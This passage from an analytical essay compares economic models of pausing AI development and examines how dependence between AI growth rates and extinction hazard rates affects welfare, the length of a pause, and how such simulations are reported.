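*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns, by waiting, whether a new technology has seriously harmful uses. Each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to the new one, whose quality grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have such uses, which the paper calls a disaster, a sector using it suffers yearly damage of d times the technology's quality, where d differs between sectors. With probability η, that sector then can't switch back to the old technology.

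The planner doesn't know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this learning goes equally fast however many sectors have switched. The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least damage. When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner switches a sector if its d is below a threshold L:

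L = 1 + (ρ − gN)·[(1 − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − gO)]

Here ρ is the discount rate, gN and gO are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and R is the old technology's quality divided by the new one's. The parameter μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is its yearly arrival rate if one is.

Faster growth of the new technology has two opposing effects on the threshold L. It makes R fall faster, which raises L because the new technology's advantage widens. It also shrinks ρ − gN, which lowers L because the damage in sectors that can't switch back grows at the rate gN. The second effect is larger after some date, so in the long run a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. As gN approaches the discount rate ρ, the best level of adoption falls to zero. Most of the technology's benefits then lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value,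 while a disaster would do enormous damage.

In their main example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors can't switch back to the old technology. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

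This result differs from the ten-year example, where linking growth to danger made learning less valuable, because the two links are different. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner knows the growth rate, and growth affects the size of the harm but not the probability of a disaster. Faster growth therefore makes it more important to know how likely a disaster is, and the planner can still learn about that by waiting. In the ten-year example, growth and danger are both unknown and each helps to predict the other, so less remains to be learned that could change the decision.

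A simulation could contain both links. If the faster technology also had a 40% chance of causing a disaster instead of 20%, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would delay full adoption from about year 59 to about year 76. An analyst who adds this second link should connect gN to μ and leave the damage formula unchanged, to avoid counting the first link twice.

The result reverses when damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, so that faster growth calls for faster adoption. Extinction clearly counts as large damage, but the model measures damage in goods and assumes a risk-neutral planner. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that existential risk may not trade off against consumption at the constant rate they assume. They also warn that any chance of large damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small.

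### Lowering the hazard rate

A pause could also make AI safer. Suppose that safety work halves the hazard rate δ in every draw of the ten-year example, with γ = 2. This raises the expected welfare of using AI by 0.248 if high growth comes with high hazard, 0.238 if the two are independent and 0.228 if high growth comes with low hazard. The gain is largest under positive dependence because halving δ saves the most lives when the hazard is high, and those draws also have high growth, so each survivor is better off.

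The three figures are close because utility is capped when γ = 2. Under log utility the gains are 0.281, 0.256 and 0.231.

Part of the gain from safety work disappears if society can refuse to use AI. When high growth comes with high hazard and γ = 2, the best choice without safety work is to stop, which gives welfare of 6. Halving the hazard rate raises welfare to 6.241, a gain of 0.241. This is still the largest gain of the three cases, but by a smaller margin.

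The ranking also depends on what kind of safety work is possible. Halving δ reduces risk far more in the dangerous world than in the safe one. A measure that lowered δ by the same 0.1 percentage points in both worlds would raise survival by the same proportion in each. Its gain would then be proportional to the expected welfare of using AI, which is lowest under positive dependence. Positive dependence therefore slightly lowers the gain in this example, to 0.0602 from 0.0604 under independent draws, whereas it raises the gain from halving δ.

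Extremely dangerous worlds are another exception. Halving the hazard rate δ raises the chance of survival most when the chance of extinction over the whole period would otherwise be 75%. Above that, the gain shrinks because extinction remains likely even at half the hazard rate. If the richest worlds were also nearly certain to end in extinction, halving δ would do less good there than in moderately dangerous worlds.

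### Safety spending and the value of life

In his spending model, Jones shows that the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of the percentage by which risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the extinction risk, and the value of remaining life in years of consumption. A correlation between any two of these changes the average of the product.

Jones's simulation draws the extinction risk from 0 to 2% and the value of life from 90 to 270 years of consumption. If the two are independent, the expected loss from extinction averages 1% × 180, or 1.8 years of consumption. The average rises to 2.1 if the highest risks always go with the highest values of life, and falls to 1.5 if they always go with the lowest. A positive correlation would mean that AI able to extend life is also more likely to kill everyone, because the top of the value range allows for longer lives.

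The effect on spending depends on what the planner knows. If the planner must fix the spending share before learning the risk or the value of life, and the other inputs stay at their baselines, the best share depends only on the average of risk times the value of life. That share is 15.8% of GDP under independence, as in Jones's baseline, 17.5% under the strongest positive link, and 13.9% under the strongest negative link.

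If the planner knows each draw's inputs, as in Jones's simulation, the average best share with the same three inputs fixed is about 13.3% under independence, 14.1% under the positive link and 12.9% under the negative one. The positive link also raises the fraction of draws in which spending nothing is best, from 13% to about 17%, because it pairs the lowest risks with the lowest values of life.

A link between the extinction risk and the share of it that spending can remove would matter more. If alignment turns out to be hard, that could both raise the risk and make spending less effective at reducing it. In the extreme case where the highest risks always go with the smallest removable shares, the average removable risk falls to 0.33%, from 0.5% under independence, and the planner who must commit in advance spends 11.5% of GDP instead of 15.8%. An analyst who links risk to the benefits of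 AI but leaves out this connection may therefore overstate the case for spending.

### What delay costs

A pause that produced no new knowledge and made AI no safer would only postpone the benefits. At a 3% discount rate, a one-year delay reduces the gain from using AI by about 3%. In the ten-year example with log utility, that loss is 0.014 if growth and hazard are independent, 0.012 if high growth comes with high hazard, and 0.015 if high growth comes with low hazard. The loss is smallest under positive dependence because AI is worth less in that case.

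The table combines these effects by showing how long a pause society should accept in return for a given result. It uses the ten-year example with log utility and a 3% discount rate, and assumes consumption stays at today's level during the pause.

| What the pause achieves | Independent draws | High growth with high hazard | High growth with low hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society learns both g and δ | 10.3 years | 0 | 16.7 years |
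| Safety work halves δ | 14.5 years | 17.2 years | 12.2 years |

In this example, positive dependence justifies a 17-year pause to halve the hazard rate, but not even a day's pause to learn. Under negative dependence, learning justifies a longer pause than halving the hazard rate does. Two governments that agree on the odds of growth and the odds of danger could therefore disagree about the purpose of a pause if they assume different dependence between the two.

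With γ = 2, positive dependence also strengthens the case for stopping, because it makes not starting the better choice unless something changes. Waiting then loses nothing. Halving the hazard rate would add 0.24 to expected welfare, compared with 0.06 for learning both growth and hazard. If high growth came with low hazard instead, learning both would add 0.35 and halving the hazard rate 0.23.

Positive dependence can favour either stopping or going ahead. It makes benefit-cost ratios more similar across possible worlds, so one decision suits most of them. That decision is to stop if the ratios are low compared with the value of a year of life, and to go ahead if they are high, as in the example under log utility.

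### Published models of a pause

An extension written for effective altruists adds a six-month pause to Jones's simple model. AI brings 30% growth and a 1% hazard rate, and the economy grows at 2% without it. The pause lowers the hazard rate by either a tenth or a twentieth. It raises welfare only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard rate falls by a tenth. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future, while losses are around 0.4%.

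When each year of pausing instead cuts the hazard rate by about 10% and the planner chooses how long to pause, the original results include pauses of 5 and 13 years. In August 2025 the author reported that the code behind these results had stopped at local optima, and that corrected code finds non-zero pauses in more cases. Recalculating the model with γ = 2 and a 2% discount rate gives a best pause of about 14 years, which raises welfare by about 1%. The original claim that cautious planners gain nothing from pausing therefore isn't reliable.

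That model uses one growth rate and one hazard rate at a time, so it has no link between the two across possible worlds. Its pause only makes AI safer, and the planner learns nothing from it. This case corresponds to the second row of the table, where positive dependence lengthens the pause.

Bostrom also fixes the benefits, which he counts in years of life, separately from the danger. In his basic timing model, people die at a yearly rate m0 before superintelligence and at a lower rate m1 if the launch succeeds. Safety work lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone at a rate r. Waiting is worthwhile until that chance has fallen to

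p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Bostrom sets m0 at 1/40 and m1 at 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, p* is 18.6%, so a launch that would now carry a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and one that would carry a 50% risk should wait about nine years. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, p* is 3.4%, and the launch with a 50% risk should wait only about four years. If it removes 1% a year, p* is 69%, and the planner launches at once despite the 50% risk. The wait is shorter when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the risk falls quickly.

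A link between risk and life expectancy would change these results considerably. In the earlier example, success brings a life expectancy of 60 or 1,400 years and an immediate launch carries a risk of 10% or 90%, each with even odds. Safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the planner must choose the launch date before learning which values are true. The best wait is 9.6 years if the two are independent, 14.9 years if the longer life expectancy comes with the higher risk, and zero if it comes with the lower risk. This version of Bostrom's model has no discounting, so the longer lives dominate the calculation, and the best wait depends mostly on the risk that comes with them.

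Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary over time. He expects researchers to make their fastest progress just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause can also be worth the delay because it provides information about the system's risk. In one version, the planner initially considers seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, equally likely and tests the system each time safety work has removed another 20% of the remaining risk. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The planner launches early if the tests go well and waits if they don't.

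That version has the same benefits at all seven risk levels. Under positive dependence, passing a test would lower both the estimated risk and the estimated benefits of the system. Their effects on the decision would partly cancel, so a test would change it less often. Under negative dependence, a pass would lower the estimated risk and raise the estimated benefits, so testing would be worth more.

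Bostrom lists ways that a pause could backfire, such as driving development to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computing hardware could also keep improving during the pause, making progress more explosive once it ends. These effects would raise the hazard rate after the pause, so a simulation should include them in the formula for δ.

### Who counts in the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach. He criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive now, when Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the value of future generations. He also thinks the calculation misrepresents what living people want. He argues that most would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and that many care about descendants who don't yet exist. Finally, he objects that Bostrom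 never mentions consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

Bostrom states some of these limits himself. He leaves future generations for later work and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He also suggests that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents may roughly cancel out. Häggström thinks leaving future generations for later is an inadequate defence. In his view, Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first, because policymakers may act on it before the later work exists.

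Meeting Häggström's first objection by counting future people raises the loss from extinction in every world and so lengthens the best wait. The covariance stays the same if the number and welfare of those people don't depend on how powerful AI becomes, but it grows if powerful AI would let far more people live, and live better. In that case, a link between power and danger matters much more. The objection about consent doesn't depend on the correlation, because a policy can have the highest expected welfare and still impose a risk that most people refuse.

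### Limits on how long a pause can last

In the models so far, the planner can wait as long as necessary, but a leading AI company or country may have only about a year before a rival catches up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to limit the delay to 12 months. In the model, a laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, research on stronger systems and safety research. The scenario is based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it.

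Benefits and danger are linked in Gan's model, but within a single world. As capability rises, the quality of the services that customers receive improves tenfold, and the hazard before any protection from safety research rises steeply. The value of a short pause, in cumulative hazard avoided per month, is

m·A − w

where A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current system while waiting. At the start, with safety research at its usual share of computing power, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It becomes negative after about 16 months, when the current system is already dangerous and little hazard remains ahead. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research computing moved to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

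The benefit depends on safety research being productive, which nobody has measured. If the research achieves nothing, permanently limiting the computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's example, because the laboratory spends longer operating dangerous systems. Gan calculates that no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. Spending a year on safety and then following the normal development path works if the research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

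Gan varies only the productivity of safety research across possible worlds. The danger at each level of capability and the value of the services stay the same, and Gan reports the lost services and the risk without weighing one against the other. An analyst who wanted a welfare figure would have to decide how the danger and the value of the services vary together. In a world with twice the danger at every level of capability, meeting the same ceiling would require one more halving of the risk. That would take at least 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety research at the assumed productivity. Under positive dependence, those extra months would fall in the worlds where customers lose most by waiting, so the strict ceiling would save more valuable futures but also increase the losses from delay.

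A pause shared with rivals could last longer, but Gan (2026) argues that it too would have a limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI while continuing safety research. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could catch up with the frozen frontier. The other country would have less time to respond, and deterring a breach would require more monitoring. In the main example, the agreement remains worthwhile for both countries through month 18.9. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring instead extends it to month 31.8.

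Gan assumes the national payoffs, so the example can't show how a link between growth and danger would move these dates. A positive link would raise both the benefit of avoiding a race and the prize for winning one, so the agreement would last longer only if the first effect were larger. All of Gan's dates fall well short of the 10 to 17 years that a pause could be worth in the ten-year example.

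## What to report when the dependence is unknown

An analyst who doesn't know how growth rates and hazard rates depend on each other can still calculate how much the dependence could change expected welfare. The marginal distributions limit the possible joint distributions, so expected welfare has a highest and a lowest possible value.

### The limits on any pairing

Suppose the chance of fast growth is a and the chance of a high hazard rate is b. The chance P that both occur must satisfy

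max(a + b − 1, 0) ≤ P ≤ min(a, b).

The upper limit holds because two events can't happen together more often than the rarer one happens. The lower limit holds because P can't be negative and because the chance that at least one event occurs, a + b − P, can't exceed 1. If a is 30% and b is 20%, P lies between 0 and 20%, and is 6% if the events are independent. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits exist without information about the dependence. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) adds that George Boole knew the inequality by 1854.

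For percentiles p and q, written as fractions, every copula C(p, q) lies between max(p + q − 1, 0) and min(p, q). These limits are called the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and both are copulas. The upper bound is perfect positive dependence, where the growth rate and the hazard rate have the same percentile in every draw. The lower bound is perfect negative dependence, where their percentiles always add to 100.

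Expected welfare, the average of survival S times utility u, is lowest under perfect positive dependence between growth g and the hazard rate δ, and highest under perfect negative dependence. Suppose one draw has S = 0.99 and u = 6.2, and another has S = 0.86 and u = 6.8. Their products add up to 11.99. Swapping the two utilities raises the total to 12.06, because the higher utility now goes with the better chance of survival. Repeating such swaps raises the total until the draws with the highest survival also have the highest utility. The reverse order gives the lowest total. Since S falls as δ rises and u rises with g, the total is highest when high growth is paired with low hazard rates and lowest when it is paired with high ones.

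Two runs therefore give the full range of expected welfare when society fixes the years of AI use in advance. In the two-value example with γ = 2, the range is 5.992 to 6.036. Stopping gives 6, which is inside that range, so the analyst can't recommend either option without a view on the dependence. With the uniform ranges used earlier (g from 0 to 20%, δ from 0 to 2%), expected welfare is between 5.940 and 5.965, so stopping beats ten years of use whatever the dependence.

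The bounds can also rule out some effects of tail dependence. In the earlier example, where 1% of worlds have 100% growth and 1% have a 30% hazard rate, AI use was worth 0.176 more than stopping under log utility and independent draws. Perfect positive dependence cuts that gain to 0.085, which is the lower bound, so no copula could make stopping the better choice.

If AI may also lengthen lives, the calculation has a third uncertain input. Expected welfare is highest when fast growth, long lives and safety all go together. The lowest value is harder to find because it would require each of the three to run opposite to the other two. That is impossible, since growth and longer lives must move together if both run opposite to safety. Ferson and colleagues warn of the same obstacle in finding the narrowest distribution for a sum of three numbers.

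### Why varying the correlation can be too narrow

Analysts often report both expected welfare and the share of draws in which a policy is worthwhile. Ferson and colleagues show that running a simulation at every correlation from −1 to 1 can badly understate the uncertainty about such shares, because many joint distributions have the same correlation. The table applies their point to the uniform ranges, with γ = 2. Its last column gives the share of draws in which the benefit-cost ratio exceeds 6, the level at which starting to use AI becomes worthwhile in Jones's simple model.

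| Assumption about dependence | Expected welfare, ten years of use | Share of draws with g/δ above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 5.953 | 70% |
| Gaussian copula, any correlation from −1 to 1 | 5.940 to 5.965 | 62.5% to 100% |
| Positive quadrant dependence | 5.940 to 5.953 | 40% to 100% |
| No assumption | 5.940 to 5.965 | 40% to 100% |

The Gaussian copula covers the whole range of expected welfare but misses a large part of the range of shares. For example, the share falls to about 40% if the hazard rate is just over a sixth of the growth rate in the slowest-growing 60% of worlds and unrelated to growth in the rest. The slow worlds then all narrowly fail the test, while the rest pass because their growth is above 12% and the hazard rate never exceeds 2%. This joint distribution has a rank correlation of 0.36, at which a Gaussian copula would give a share above 70%.

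Knowing that the dependence is positive doesn't raise the 40% limit, because the arrangement just described satisfies positive quadrant dependence. Ferson and colleagues find more generally that when the form of the dependence is uncertain, knowing its sign or even the correlation often narrows the result very little. For expected welfare, however, knowing the sign cuts the range roughly in half.

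Probability bounds analysis carries ranges through the whole calculation. The analyst describes each uncertain input with a probability box, or p-box, which gives upper and lower limits on the chance that the input falls below each possible value. The analyst then combines the boxes, using the Fréchet limits wherever the dependence is unknown. If the model and the boxes are correct, the resulting limits are certain to contain the true distribution.

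In an engineering example, Ferson and colleagues estimate the chance that a pump bursts a pressure tank, which depends on failures of six components. If the failures are independent, the chance is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system runs. With no assumption about dependence, it lies between 3 and 14 in 100,000. The higher figure deserves attention because a common cause, such as a fire, could disable several components at once.

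The same method can account for uncertainty about both the dependence and the marginals. Suppose the analyst in the two-value example knows only that the higher hazard rate is between 1% and 2%. With no assumption about dependence, expected welfare lies between 5.858 and 6.180. That range is about seven times as wide as the one from unknown dependence alone, and most of the extra width would remain even if the analyst knew that growth and danger were independent.

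Ferson and colleagues accept that wide limits may be too vague to support a decision. They recommend starting with no assumption about dependence and narrowing the limits as evidence arrives, rather than assuming independence until there is reason not to. They think people should respond to a result too uncertain to act on by collecting more data. That works better for pressure tanks than for AI, because no amount of test data would show how often extinction follows from fast growth. Analysts of AI will usually have to add judgment about plausible correlations to get a usable answer.

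### What official guidance requires

The US Environmental Protection Agency had to deal with correlated inputs in its studies of pollution and health. Its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) lists eight conditions for an acceptable study. One is that analysts discuss any moderate to strong correlations between inputs, account for them, and describe their effect on the results.

When analysts suspect a dependence but lack the data to measure it, as they do with AI, EPA also says they should test how sensitive their findings are to "a range of different assumed dependencies" and report the results. EPA considers this especially important for the inputs that most affect the model's results and when a study is concerned with the upper end of the distribution. Jones's spending study would fall short of this standard because it doesn't specify how its inputs vary together. However,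 EPA wrote its principles for environmental assessments, and economists have no equivalent rule.

JCGM 101:2008, the measurement scientists' guide to Monte Carlo methods, similarly requires analysts to assign a joint distribution to any inputs that aren't independent.

EPA also tells analysts to run more simulations than they think necessary, repeat the runs with different random numbers, and check that the averages and tails stabilize. This matters here because the effect of dependence can be smaller than the random error. In the two-value example, welfare varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Averaging 10,000 draws leaves a typical error of 0.005, which can move the estimated break-even correlation by about 0.24 in either direction. A million draws reduce that shift to about 0.024. Reordering the same draws for each assumed correlation also helps, because average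 survival and average utility then stay the same from run to run.

### When correlations are safe to ignore

Some risk analysts have argued that correlations seldom matter much. Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, looked for rules of thumb for when an analyst can safely ignore them, using standard formulas for how errors combine. They covered normal and lognormal inputs with linear correlations. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, extended the question to uniform and triangular distributions and to sums, products and ratios of two inputs. They found that the effects of correlation in the main part of the distribution were small unless both the correlation and the variances were large, and that the choice of input distributions probably mattered more.

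Ferson and colleagues answer that people have stretched the 1992 result too far. They say it applies to small correlations and to the means of simple arithmetic functions, whereas many risk models are nonlinear, many dependencies don't fit a single coefficient, and analysts usually care most about the tails. One of their own examples, the product of two normal variables with means of 5 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 2, supports both sides. As the correlation goes from −1 to 1, the mean of the product rises only from 48 to 52, but its standard deviation rises from 2.9 to 20.5.

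The AI growth rate g and the hazard rate δ are the two dominant inputs in Jones's simple model, and they don't clearly meet the conditions for ignoring a correlation. Nobody has shown that their correlation is small, and the uncertainty about δ is very large. If g and δ are lognormal, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1.5 in their logarithms (the values used earlier) and a correlation of 0.32 between the logarithms, ignoring the correlation overstates the average benefit-cost ratio by 27%. If both standard deviations were 0.2, the error would be only 1.3%.

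The objection is stronger for expected welfare, which is an average and has a limited response to growth when γ is above 1. In the uniform example with γ = 2, no joint distribution moves expected welfare more than about 0.012 from its value under independence. Replacing the uniform growth distribution with a triangular one over the same range, with a peak at 10%, raises expected welfare by 0.030. Bukowski and colleagues would therefore be right to tell this analyst to spend more time on the shape of the growth distribution than on the correlation.

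That advice would fail if a few worlds have explosive growth and utility is logarithmic, if AI lengthens lives, or if two options are nearly equal. An analyst can't tell which situation applies without running the calculation at both extremes of dependence, which takes two extra runs.

### Planning for the worst plausible dependence

Instead of choosing one joint distribution, a planner could guard against the worst one. Lashkari writes this ambiguity-averse rule as a choice of action a that solves

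max over a, min over π in Π, of π(a)·u_E + (1 − π(a))·u_N.

Here π(a) is the probability of catastrophe under action a, u_E and u_N are the utilities with and without a catastrophe, and Π is the set of probabilities the planner considers possible. For each action, the planner finds the lowest expected utility that any probability in Π gives, then chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest.

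Lashkari's set contains probabilities of catastrophe. If the planner accepts the marginal distributions of g and δ but no particular way of pairing them, the set contains joint distributions instead. Perfect positive dependence is then the least favourable case for AI use. In the two-value example with γ = 2, the planner would value ten years of use at 5.992 and choose to stop. Learning both rates first or halving the hazard rate would still be better than stopping, if either cost nothing.

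Perfect dependence is an extreme assumption, so a planner might consider only a narrower range of correlations. If the highest plausible correlation were 0.5, ten years of use would be worth 6.003 at worst, slightly better than stopping. The result of this rule therefore depends on the highest correlation the planner considers plausible, and no evidence determines that value precisely.

A planner who assigns probabilities to the possible correlations may decide differently. Suppose −0.2 and 0.8, the limits found earlier to be compatible with a correlation of 0.6 across survey respondents, are equally likely. Expected welfare in the two-value example is linear in the correlation, so a planner who maximises it needs only the average, 0.3. Using AI is then worth 6.007, which is better than stopping. A planner who guards against the worst case assumes 0.8, values using AI at 5.997 and stops.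 Both planners have the same evidence and the same γ, and their decisions differ only because of how they treat a correlation they can't measure.

If the planner also allowed the higher hazard rate to be anywhere from 1% to 2%, the worst case would fall from 5.992 to 5.858. A worst-case rule will therefore usually respond far more to the range chosen for δ than to the range for the correlation.

### A reporting procedure

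Four steps cover most of what a reader needs to judge a simulation of AI's growth and danger.

1. State the joint assumption and the reason for it, even if the assumption is independence, and list the mechanisms that the model's formulas already contain.
2. Run negative, zero and positive dependence. Perfect negative and perfect positive dependence give the limits for expected welfare with two inputs. If both lead to the same decision, no correlation or copula can change it, although the size of the gain may still vary.
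3. Vary the tail. If the limits disagree, or if the analyst reports shares of draws, the simulation should use several copulas at the same overall correlation, including one that makes joint extremes common.
4. Name the correlation at which the decision changes, then compare it with the range that the evidence and expert judgment allow.

In the two-value example with γ = 2, the run with perfect positive dependence favours stopping and the other two runs favour AI use, so the last two steps are needed. The decision changes at a Kendall correlation of about 0.65 with a Gaussian copula, 0.64 with a Gumbel and 0.62 with a Clayton, so tail dependence hardly matters here.
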